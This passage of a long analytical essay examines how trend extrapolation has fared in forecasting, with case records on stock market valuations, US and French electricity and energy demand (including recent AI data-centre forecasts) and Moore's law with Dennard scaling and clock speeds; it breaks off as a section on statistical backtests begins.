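Companies can keep paying dividends, and their earnings can keep growing as long as the economy does. Valuations can rise for years but not indefinitely, because investors would have to pay ever more for the same profits.

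Changes in valuation can nevertheless dominate stock returns for decades. Loomis recounts Buffett's comparison of two 17-year periods. From the end of 1964 to the end of 1981, US GDP almost quintupled, but the Dow went from 874 to 875. Interest rates on long-term government bonds had risen from 4% to more than 15%, so investors would pay far less for shares. In the second period, interest rates fell, profits eventually rose strongly, and the Dow rose more than tenfold.

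The broader S&P 500 index suggests how much of that second rise could last. Investors paid about 8 times annual earnings for its shares at the end of 1981 and about 32 times at the end of 1998. This fourfold increase added around 8.5% a year to the index's growth, while earnings grew by only 5.4% a year. Another 17 years like those would have taken the valuation to about 130 times earnings. Elias and Kadlec chose lower growth rates than the boom's, but these still required valuations to rise from an already extreme level. If earnings had grown at 5.5% a year from the end of 1999, valuations would have had to rise by about three-quarters by 2016 to meet Elias's 9%, and triple by 2020 to meet Kadlec's 11%.

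In 1999, Buffett used interest rates and profits to forecast that investors would earn about 6% a year after costs over the next 17 years. The Dow returned 5.9% a year with dividends included but before costs, which he put at about a percentage point. His forecast was slightly too optimistic, but far closer than those of the investors in the survey.

The same breakdown applies to newer forecasts. In February 2026, with the Dow just above 50,000, President Trump predicted that it would double by 2029. Lair calculates that this requires growth of about 19% a year. If earnings grew at 6% a year, valuations would also have to rise by nearly 60% in four years.

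In his letter for 2007, Buffett applied similar reasoning to company pension funds, which assumed an average return of 8%. They held 28% of their money in bonds and cash, on which he expected no more than 5%, so the rest had to earn 9.2%. Even if share prices again rose 5.3% a year, dividends of 2% would bring the return to only about 7% after modest costs. This objection is much harder to answer than the one about 24,000,000, because a fund manager who disagrees has to say which part of the return will be higher.

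### The markets left out of the record

All these calculations use American prices, and the United States had an unusually good century. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, assembled share price indices for 39 countries. Between 1921 and 1996, American prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation, the fastest of all. The median for the other countries was 0.8%. Over 75 years, an investment grows about 24-fold at the American rate and less than twofold at the median rate, excluding dividends.

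This is survivorship bias. People study the American market because it did well, then treat its average return as normal. An investor in 1921 could not have known which country to choose. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, lists what went wrong elsewhere, including war, expropriation and financial crises. The American average does not reflect these risks, which the country happened to escape.

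However, the problem is smaller for someone who invested everywhere than the median country suggests. The investment site Monevator lists annual returns since 1900, including dividends and after inflation, of 6.9% for the United States, 3.6% for Japan and 1.7% for Italy, but 6% for the world as a whole. Successful markets grew to make up most of the total, so a worldwide investor would have shared in their gains.

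Japan shows that a good record can mislead even in a rich country at peace. The Nikkei 225, its best-known share index, rose from 6,569 at the end of 1979 to 38,916 at the end of 1989, or about 19.5% a year. Another decade at that rate would have taken it to roughly 230,000. It ended 1999 at 18,934 and did not close above its 1989 peak until February 2024.

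## Case record: electricity and energy use

Electricity demand used to grow far more steadily than share prices, which made it look safer to extrapolate. From the 1950s to the early 1970s, planners in most Western countries assumed that demand would double every ten years, or grow by about 7% a year. They needed a rule like this because large power stations take years to plan and build, so utilities have to invest based on the demand they expect a decade later. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 report by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes how most American utilities extended the trend line, ignoring economic growth and customers' response to prices.

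The rule had a good record. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that US electricity use grew 8.5% a year in the 1950s and 7.4% a year in the 1960s.

### Why the rule held and then failed

A feedback loop sustained the growth. Larger power stations generated more electricity from each tonne of fuel, so inflation-adjusted prices fell for about 20 years. Cheaper electricity encouraged people to buy refrigerators, televisions and air conditioners, and the extra demand justified still larger stations. But engineers were running out of ways to make the stations more efficient, and households that already had air conditioning didn't need to add it again.

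In 1973 Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and fuel prices jumped. From 1970 to 1982 the average US electricity price rose by about 4% a year after inflation. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1% a year in 1960–72 to 2.6% in 1973–82, so by 1982 customers used about a third less than they would have at the old growth rate.

Total energy use, which also includes motor fuel and heating, stopped growing. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg reports in *Energy in Retrospect* (1990) that the United States used 74 quads (quadrillion British thermal units) in both 1973 and 1986. Most forecasters in the early 1970s had expected about 115 by 1985.

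Weinberg lists four rival explanations and finds some truth in each. Economists credited higher prices and slower economic growth. Others pointed to the shift from manufacturing to services and to households that already owned the main appliances. Conservationists credited more efficient technology. A fourth group argued that electrification had made industry more productive, so output grew faster than energy use.

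The break in electricity growth looks less sudden in absolute terms. Ritchie finds in *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?* that American power stations added about 40 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) to their output each year in the 1950s and 1960s, and closer to 100 TWh a year in the next three decades. Because the additions then held roughly steady while the total kept rising, the percentage growth rate fell to 4.2% in the 1970s, 3.0% in the 1980s and 2.4% in the 1990s. A planner who assumed constant additions would have forecast output much better than one who assumed a constant percentage.

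### The forecasts and their cost

For years, utility forecasters treated the slowdown as an anomaly. Every year they forecast peak summer demand for each of the next ten years, because utilities have to build enough capacity to meet it. From 1974 each forecast was lower than the one before, but at first they were still too high. By 1983 forecasters expected growth of 2.9% a year, which was about right.

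The most ambitious projections were for nuclear power. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected 734 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. One large reactor supplies about one gigawatt. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 98 gigawatts. The commission overestimated total energy use by only 38%, so most of the nuclear error came from its assumptions about how cheap reactors would become and how much of the market they would win. The commission also had a motive to be optimistic, because it wanted utilities to buy reactors.

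France's official nuclear advisers, the PEON commission, started from the doubling rule. *Nuclear Power*, by Global Chance, a French group critical of the industry, compares the commission's forecasts with actual consumption in TWh.

| Year | Forecast in 1964 | Forecast in 1973 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 150 | – | 140 |
| 1975 | 205 | 195 | 181 |
| 1980 | 290 | 280 | 249 |
| 1985 | 410 | 400 | 303 |
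| 2000 | – | 750 | 430 |

By 1973 the commission no longer expected demand to double every decade indefinitely. Its forecast for 1985 to 2000 implied growth of only 4.3% a year, but actual growth was 2.4%, and the forecast for 2000 was 74% too high. The ranges it published later were too narrow. In 1978 it expected consumption of 350 to 450 TWh in 1990, and the next year it raised the bottom of that range to 400 TWh. Actual consumption was 349 TWh.

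American utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. They had already spent almost $10 billion in 1982 dollars, more than $30 billion at today's prices, on the 26 sites where spending was highest. They also finished many power stations before customers needed them. Capacity exceeded peak demand by 21% in 1973, and by about 37% when the excess was at its highest. Paying for construction weakened the companies' finances. In 1970 almost 80% of them had one of the two highest credit ratings, but by the early 1980s fewer than a quarter did.

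Bad forecasts were only partly to blame for the utilities' troubles. Inflation also hurt them, and the real cost of building a nuclear plant rose more than fivefold between those finished in 1971 and those due in the 1980s. France's state utility cancelled no orders, and Global Chance blames it for lasting overcapacity. But the French reactors had some benefit because, as Weinberg notes, they also replaced imported oil.

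### A review of forecasts for 2000

Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, compared forecasts of American energy use in 2000, all made more than two decades ahead, with actual use. They marked actual use on a chart of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s, which the US Department of Energy had assembled in 1979, and then examined examples of six forecasting methods. The table gives some of their examples in exajoules, a unit slightly smaller than a quad.

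| Forecast for 2000 | Method | Exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends, engineering and judgement | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Growth of 3.6% a year | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree, revised 1975 | Allowance for higher prices and new policies | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Statistical model of the economy | 168 | +63% |
| Actual | | 103 | |

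Actual use was at the very bottom of the range of forecasts on the chart, so anyone who had treated that range as a measure of uncertainty would have thought the outcome barely possible. Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters systematically understated their uncertainty because they allowed for errors inside their models but not for events the models left out.

Hudson and Jorgenson assumed energy prices for 2000 that were close to the real ones, yet they overestimated consumption by more than 60%. Models of this kind give the right answer for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the actual ones, because they cannot represent a lasting effect of the 1970s price shocks. The shocks led people to develop and buy more efficient machines, which did not disappear when energy became cheaper again.

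More elaborate methods did not reliably improve forecasts. In one study of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, statistical models of the economy did no better than trend lines and judgement. A visiting scholar at an international research institute used a hand calculator to reproduce almost exactly the results of the institute's multimillion-dollar energy study, because those results followed directly from a few input assumptions.

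Forecasts based on what people used energy for sometimes did better than extrapolations of past growth. By the late 1970s nearly every household in California's Sacramento valley had air conditioning, and the state's energy commission correctly inferred that growth in electricity demand would slow. In 1976 the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who studied how efficient buildings and machines could become, published a scenario that almost exactly matched total US energy use in 2000. But the scenario showed energy use falling by then, when it was actually rising, and included far more renewable energy than the country had.

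A forecast can get the total nearly right because its errors cancel out. Weinberg describes a 1953 report in which Palmer Putnam put the maximum plausible world energy demand in 2000 at 436 quads, close to the actual figure of around 400. Putnam had assumed rapid growth in energy use per person and a population that would not exceed 6 billion even by 2050, but the world passed 6 billion in 1999.

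The review is strong evidence that forecasters were overconfident, but weaker evidence that extrapolations usually come out too high. Its dozens of forecasts concern one country and one target year, and the same oil shocks threw off nearly all of them, so their errors are not independent. Forecasters have also underestimated growth, notably in solar power. Some of the forecasts in the review influenced energy policy, so they may have helped to prevent the growth they predicted.

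### Computers and the grid

In a May 1999 *Forbes* article, Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet used 8% of US electricity and that all computers and chips together used 13%. They wrote that it was reasonable to project that the digital economy would need half the grid within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces the article and the quarrel that followed.

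With total electricity demand growing by 3% a year, computers could have gone from 13% of it to half in ten years only if their own use had grown by about 18% a year. The starting figure was also wrong. Huber and Mills assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, but specialists replied that a computer and monitor drew about 150. Even at 1,000 watts, the 12 hours of use a week that Huber and Mills assumed comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, not the 1,000 they wrote. *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (December 1999), by researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, corrected the inputs and gave an estimate for the internet about eight times lower, which would be around 1% of US electricity.

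Data centres used roughly twice as much electricity in 2005 as in 2000. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, Schmidt and Das, 2025) reports that the industry then worked on efficiency, and that electricity use hardly grew between 2010 and 2018. It also reports that the computing done per unit of energy has doubled about every 2.6 years since 2000. At that pace, the same electricity would support more than eight times as much computing after eight years. A forecaster who knew exactly how fast computing would grow could therefore still have been badly wrong about electricity use.

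AI broke this balance because companies bought all the AI chips they could get, whatever their efficiency, and developers used the efficiency gains to train bigger models. The *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity. Berkeley Lab reported in December 2024 that their electricity use had tripled in a decade.

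Even estimates of data centers' current electricity use differ. E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%* cites an industry think tank's figure of 256 TWh, or 6% of US electricity, while The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* attributes its 7% figure to the International Energy Agency. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since Smith and colleagues exclude cryptocurrency mining. But forecasters who start from 5% and 7% will disagree widely about 2030 even if they assume the same growth rate.

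### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

In the 1970s American utilities lowered their demand forecasts every year, and now they are raising them. In 2022 they expected summer peak demand to grow by 24 gigawatts over five years. According to Wilson and colleagues, the forecast rose to 38 gigawatts in 2023, 64 in 2024 and 166 in 2025. In the 2025 forecasts, total electricity use grows by 5.7% a year until 2030, compared with 0.2% a year in the 2010s.

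Data centres account for about 90 of the 166 gigawatts. Wilson and colleagues think that is roughly 25 gigawatts too many, because estimates based on chip shipments and known projects are much lower. Double counting is one likely reason, since a developer often asks several utilities for terms before choosing a site, and each may add the project to its own forecast. Koomey and colleagues examined 14 utilities and grid operators that cover about three-quarters of US generation, and found that projections made between 2009 and 2023 also typically exceeded actual output. NVIDIA, which sells AI chips, paid for that study, but the comparison uses figures that utilities file with a federal regulator.

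Later forecasts are lower but still imply a sharp change. The consulting firm ICF expects US electricity use to rise by 39% by 2035 (Howland 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*), which is roughly 3.5% a year. Smith and colleagues forecast that data centres alone will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of US electricity, which requires growth of more than 22% a year from 2024. Huber and Mills expected a share more than four times as large by 2009, though they also counted home computers and chip factories.

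Demand is growing, but much more slowly than the utilities' forecasts require. US electricity use rose by 2.1% in 2025, and data centres supplied about half of the increase. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects growth of 2.2% in 2026 and 1.6% in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026). If the agency is right, use would have to grow by more than 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the level that utilities forecast in 2025. The country last sustained such growth in the 1950s.

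A shortfall this time could occur because power stations are not built soon enough to meet demand, whereas in the 1970s utilities built them for demand that did not appear. *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi 2026) reports that average weekly peaks in Texas exceeded the 2023 record for six weeks in the summer of 2026. *Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden 2026) reports that the consultancy Ascend Analytics expects more than 80% of the large new loads seeking a connection there to lack matching generation by 2030.

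Forecasters now acknowledge more uncertainty than they did in the 1970s. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) contains 11 scenarios, which the agency describes as "not a set of predictions". Smith and colleagues give a range of 521 to 843 TWh for data centres in 2030. They vary chip sales, equipment lifetimes and how heavily servers are used, but deliberately leave out technological breakthroughs, market shifts and shortages of grid power. The forecasters of the 1970s missed events of that kind, so the true uncertainty is wider than the range. For example, a fall in AI investment could take demand below 521 TWh.

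### How long energy use could keep growing

Physics eventually sets a limit. The physicist Tom Murphy has popularised a calculation that compares human energy use with the sunlight reaching Earth. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and sunlight arrives at about 174,000 terawatts, or 8,700 times as much. If energy use grows at an annual rate $g$, the number of years until it equals all that sunlight is

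$$n = \frac{\ln 8{,}700}{\ln(1+g)}$$

Murphy assumes that energy use grows 2.3% a year, which multiplies it by about ten every century. At that rate the answer is about 400 years, and at 30% annual growth it is about 35 years.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which limits growth in energy use even if the energy comes from nuclear power. If people released heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs (about 70% of what reaches it), they would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide they have added to the atmosphere so far. Solar panels are a partial exception, since much of the sunlight they capture would have heated the ground anyway.

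| Growth in energy use | Years until heat equals 1% of absorbed sunlight | Years until use equals all incoming sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | 181 | 399 |
| 7% a year | 61 | 134 |
| 30% a year | 16 | 35 |

These dates are for energy use, and output can grow faster than energy use, as it did in the United States after 1973. If output grew by 30% a year and energy use by 14%, energy use would equal all incoming sunlight after about 69 years, compared with 35 if both grew by 30%. Even so, output could not grow by 30% a year for centuries on Earth unless almost all of the growth came from getting more output from each unit of energy.

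The ceiling limits how long explosive growth could last, but it does not prevent it from starting. Ten years of 30% annual growth would multiply energy use by about 14, to roughly 276 terawatts, which is only 0.16% of incoming sunlight. Construction would be a much tighter constraint during that decade, because people would have to add about 13 times the capacity of today's entire energy system.

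## Case record: Moore's law

The number of components on a computer chip has kept doubling for more than 60 years, a trend known as Moore's law, whereas electricity demand in rich countries stopped doubling every decade after a couple of decades. Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, projected it only ten years ahead. Engineers expected chip speeds to keep rising along with the component count, but speeds stalled in the mid-2000s.

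### Two forecasts, ten years apart

In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early maker of integrated circuits, which combine many transistors and other components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), he asked how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of packaging over more of them, but also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. The number that minimized the cost per component was then about 50, and it had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, so he projected 65,000 components by 1975.

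Moore extrapolated from only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. But he checked for obstacles, and found that 65,000 components would fit on a quarter of a square inch with existing optical techniques. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the following decade instead of the ten he forecast, so the forecast was too high by about a factor of two.

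In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its causes. Chip area had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components in a given area. Together those changes explain a 640-fold increase, but the total was about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designers using up the empty space between components.

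Little empty space remained on the chips, so Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Chips would, he thought, keep growing and lines would keep getting finer. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Nobody could have predicted this slowdown from the total number of components per chip, which had doubled every year up to 1975. He also predicted chips with several million components within ten years, and by the mid-1980s manufacturers were selling memory chips with about two million.

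The table compares some leading chips with a path that doubles every two years from Intel's first microprocessor.

| Year | Chip | Transistors | Two-year doubling from 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 1989 | Intel 486 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| 2000 | Intel Pentium 4 | 42 million | 53 million |
| 2010 | Intel Xeon 7500 | 2.3 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2022 | NVIDIA H100 | 80 billion | 109 billion |
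| 2024 | NVIDIA Blackwell | 208 billion | 218 billion |
| 2026 | NVIDIA Rubin | 336 billion | 437 billion |

Many people quote a doubling time of 18 months instead. That figure came from Moore's Intel colleague David House, who was estimating performance growth and allowed for transistors becoming faster as well as more numerous.

### Why smaller transistors used to be faster

A transistor on a chip is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a threshold. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor $\kappa$.

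1. Each transistor takes up $1/\kappa^2$ of its former area, so $\kappa^2$ times as many fit on the chip.
2. It switches in $1/\kappa$ of the time, so the chip's clock, which sets the pace of its operations, can run $\kappa$ times as fast.
3. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to $CV^2f$. Here $C$ is its capacitance (the charge it needs for each volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the switching frequency. Capacitance falls by $\kappa$, voltage squared by $\kappa^2$, and frequency rises by $\kappa$, so each circuit uses $1/\kappa^2$ of the power.
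4. There are $\kappa^2$ times as many circuits in the same area, each using $1/\kappa^2$ of the power, so the chip gives off no more heat than before.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical value of $\kappa$ for each new generation of chips. That meant twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, on a chip that was no hotter and cost about the same. This combination depended on lowering the voltage, as the table shows for one generation.

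| Multiplied by | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

The supply voltage could not keep falling because a transistor leaks current even when it is off. Lowering the supply voltage slows the transistor unless the threshold voltage is lowered too, and leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) estimates that lowering the threshold by about 100 millivolts makes a hot chip leak ten times as much. That sensitivity depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor doesn't reduce it.

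The 1974 paper had warned that behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired". This hardly mattered for nearly thirty years, because thresholds were high enough to keep leakage negligible. By the generation of chips released around 2003 and 2004, leakage was a significant part of total power use, and lowering the voltage further would have increased that total.

The insulating layer under the gate reached a limit at about the same time. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2006) reported that the layer stopped getting thinner in 2003, at 1.2 nanometres, or three to four layers of atoms. Manufacturers got round this by switching to hafnium-based insulators, which The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) dates to 2007. Nobody found an equivalent fix for the threshold, so transistors could keep shrinking, but the voltage did not fall in step.

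Chip designers had also been using up their margin for heat. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that clock speeds had doubled with each generation, although Dennard's rules provided only a factor of 1.4. The rest came mainly from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to happen in each clock cycle. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s. Like the rising share valuations of the 1990s, shorter steps could add to growth only temporarily, because each step needs some minimum time.

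The industry had solved a similar overheating problem in the 1980s by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses power mainly when it changes state. CMOS, which had existed since 1963, cut a processor's power about tenfold. Horowitz and colleagues note that designers had grown used to relying on new technology to solve such problems. In 2004, no better type of circuit was ready to replace CMOS.

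### Forecasts of ten gigahertz

In August 2001, Intel had just released a Pentium 4 processor with a clock speed of 2 gigahertz (GHz). Paul Otellini, an Intel executive vice president, said the design should reach 10 GHz during its lifetime (Grevstad 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). The following February, *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (Markoff 2002) reported that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory. The advance was smaller than it sounded, because the equivalent part of the fastest Pentium 4 already ran at 4.4 GHz, twice the chip's advertised speed.

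The industry also published joint forecasts in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* gives the clock speeds forecast in the 1999 edition, and Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) gives those in the next edition. The trade site AnandTech's *10GHz by 2005 running at < 1 volt* made a prediction similar to Otellini's. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, went further in a PCWorld report quoted in the forum post *How is your 15 GHz Pentium 5 doing*.

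| Forecast | Year forecast | Predicted GHz | Fastest Intel desktop chip, GHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 roadmap | 2005 | 4.15 | 3.8 |
| 2001 roadmap | 2005 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| AnandTech | 2005 | 8–10 | 3.8 |
| 2001 roadmap | 2010 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Gelsinger, 2002 | 2010 | 15 | 3.9 |
| 2001 roadmap | 2013 | 19.3 | 4.0 |
| 2001 roadmap | 2016 | 28.8 | 4.4 |

The figures for 2010 onwards include the short bursts of extra speed that newer chips allow. The Pentium 4 never got past 3.8 GHz. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version and the Pentium 4's planned successor. That September, Intel's *Keynote Transcript* presented chips with two or more cores, each a complete processor, as the new direction.

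The 1999 roadmap's forecast for 2005 was only 9% too high. After two years of rapid progress, the industry raised its forecast, which made it less accurate. The 2001 roadmap's figure for 2016 was about 6.5 times too high, even though it projected that growth would slow from 26% a year before 2007 to 14% a year after 2013 because designers could not keep shortening the steps.

The reason was visible in the same roadmap. Its plan for high-performance transistors lowered the supply voltage from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 volts in 2016, and the threshold voltage from 0.19 volts to 0.003. A transistor with a threshold that low barely turns off, so the plan allowed leakage to rise a thousandfold. Doubts about whether a chip could tolerate that much leakage were also reasons to doubt the projected clock speeds.

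In the industry's defence, a roadmap lists targets for suppliers as well as predictions, and Kahng notes the tension between the two. Some engineers also gave clear warnings. An October 2003 article in ACM Queue calculated that power would become prohibitive if manufacturers simply kept doubling the circuitry, even with falling voltages. But the roadmap was slow to change. In July 2005, months after Intel had given up on 4 GHz, a roadmap representative called the next edition "significantly more aggressive" on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005). The 2005 edition had clock speeds growing about 17% a year until 2022. The projected growth rate did not drop to about 8% until 2007, and it was later cut to 4%.

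### Which series slowed

While clock speeds were rising, people could use "Moore's law" to refer to transistor counts, speed or value for money without much confusion, because all three were improving quickly. After 2004, whether the law still held depended on which one was measured.

| Measure | Until about 2004 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubled about every two years | About the same, lately by joining chips |
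| Clock speed | Doubled about every two years in the 1990s | 3.8 GHz in 2004, 6.2 GHz in 2024 |
| Speed on a single sequence of instructions | Rose more than 50% a year | Rose 3.5% a year by 2015–18 |
| Cores per processor | Usually one | Up to 192 by 2024 |

The earlier rate, 50% a year, is the National Research Council's figure for a single sequence of instructions. The later rate, 3.5%, comes from John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook on computer architecture. Over a decade, performance multiplies by nearly 60 at the earlier rate and rises by 41% at the later one.

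Extra cores speed up a program only when programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make the job more than ten times as fast. This limits graphics and neural networks much less, because they consist largely of multiplications that can run at the same time. Chip makers therefore put extra transistors into thousands of simple arithmetic units, and the resulting graphics chips became the first widely used AI accelerators.

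Advocates of the law could then cite AI performance, which was rising fast, instead of processor speed, which was not. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since buyers do care about what a chip can compute. But improvements in AI performance on a different kind of chip don't make a forecast from 2000 about the speed of ordinary software correct.

### Announcements of the end

Engineers and journalists have repeatedly said that Moore's law was about to end. In the early 1980s many engineers doubted that optical methods could print lines narrower than about a micrometre, but the industry did so within the decade. In October 1999 Markoff reported on the front page of the *New York Times* that miniaturisation was approaching a barrier. His article on accelerating chip speeds appeared less than two and a half years later. Moore himself said in 2007 that he expected the law to end in 10 to 15 years.

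The roadmaps contain many similar warnings. They mark a requirement in red, as a "red brick", when nobody knows how to meet it. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005) shows the plan for the wiring inside chips turning almost entirely red by 2010, and reports that a year of research had not improved the outlook. Manufacturers still kept shrinking the wiring after 2010. So the lack of a known solution five years ahead was a poor reason to expect the trend to stop, at least while thousands of engineers were looking for one.

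However, people who warned about heat in 2003 were right about clock speeds, and dismissing them because earlier warnings about miniaturisation had failed would have been a serious mistake. Warnings about cost may also prove right. In September 2022 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared Moore's law dead while defending the price of new graphics cards. His company had an interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim.

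### Density, cost and AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Transistors are still getting smaller, but slowly. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began volume production with its 2-nanometre process in late 2025. The name is a marketing label, and the transistors' main dimensions are considerably larger. TSMC says the process fits about 15% more transistors into a typical chip than the version of its 3-nanometre process that entered production two years earlier. Doubling every two years would have required 100% more.

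Transistor counts have kept pace because manufacturers now join chips together. NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin each connect two large pieces of silicon so that they work as one processor. Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, the number of transistors per processor doubled about every 1.9 years, while the number per piece of silicon took at least 3.7 years to double. Moore anticipated this approach in 1965, when he wrote that it might be cheaper to build large systems from smaller, separately packaged parts. Joining two pieces adds computing power, but the processor also needs about twice as much silicon and usually more electricity.

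For decades the cost of a given amount of circuitry fell by about 30% a year, according to ITRS. Whether it is still falling is disputed. At a chip conference in 2023, Milind Shah of Google presented estimates that the cost per transistor had not fallen since about 2012, although manufacturers say it has. Press reports put the price of a TSMC silicon wafer at about $20,000 for the 3-nanometre process and up to $30,000 for the 2-nanometre one. At those prices a transistor would cost about 30% more in the newer process, but lower estimates of the 2-nanometre price would remove most of the increase. If Shah is right, the fall in component costs that Moore predicted in 1965 ended more than a decade ago, even though the transistor count kept rising.

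The performance per dollar of AI chips is still improving, by about 30% a year according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, which doubles it in 2.6 years. That estimate compares chips using the same number format. Manufacturers often claim much larger gains because they include the speedup from the shorter, less precise formats that new chips support. Blackwell does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as the H100 when both use 16-bit numbers, but about 4.5 times as many when each uses the shortest format it supports, which is 4 bits for Blackwell and 8 for the H100.

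Shorter numbers save computing resources when a neural network tolerates them, and many do. But designers have already halved the length three times, from 32 bits to 4, and can halve it only twice more before reaching one bit. A forecaster who extrapolates the total improvement in AI chips is therefore projecting gains from a source with a known limit, as Moore would have done in 1975 if he had not separated out cleverness. Prices complicate the series further. NVIDIA keeps more than 70% of its revenue after production costs, so competition could make AI computing much cheaper without any technical progress, and a shortage could make it more expensive.

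### What it cost to keep the pace

The semiconductor industry's roadmap helped sustain the trend it described. Chip makers could use a new generation of manufacturing technology only if suppliers had the lenses, chemicals and measuring instruments ready at the same time. The roadmap helped coordinate this work, and more than 800 people contributed to its 2001 edition. A company that planned for slower progress risked selling an outdated product. As long as cheaper computing attracted new customers, their spending funded the next generation.

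Each generation of chips needed more capital. The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors reports that a chip factory cost $50 million in the 1980s and more than $3 billion in 2005. A leading factory now costs over $20 billion. TSMC invested about $41 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026. About two dozen companies made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do.

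Research effort grew as well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) measures it by dividing semiconductor companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an equivalent number of researchers. Keeping up the two-year doubling took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Since the pace of progress was unchanged, each researcher's contribution had fallen by about 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The paper also finds declining research productivity in the wider economy.

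An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same period, so each doubling of cumulative research came with about five doublings of density. That is a very high return, but keeping density growing exponentially still required effort to grow exponentially. If research had grown before 1971 at the rate it actually grew afterward, then stayed level from 1971 with the same return, density would have doubled about ten times by 2014. Chips would have become about 1,000 times as dense instead of roughly 3 million times.

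Anyone who extrapolated Moore's law in 1975 was therefore also assuming, perhaps without realising it, that companies would keep finding it worthwhile to fund much more research. The extrapolation held for transistor counts. Clock speeds stalled, even though the same industry and researchers were working on them and had a strong commercial reason to continue, because more spending could not stop transistors with a low threshold voltage from leaking current.

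## Statistical tests of extrapolation across many series

Forecasts of population, share prices, electricity demand and clock speeds are well known partly because they were wrong. Few people write about a forecast for the price of beer or polystyrene that was roughly right, so a list of famous failures cannot show how often extrapolation fails. Researchers can estimate how often it does by collecting many series, regardless of whether earlier forecasts of them failed, and running the same backtest on each from every past year in turn.

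### Technology costs

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected inflation-adjusted unit costs and production figures for 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They compared six forecasting rules, of which two matter most here. A generalised Moore's law has costs falling by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, has them falling by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

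$$y = B\,e^{-mt} \quad \text{(Moore)}, \qquad y = B\,x^{-w} \quad \text{(Wright)}$$

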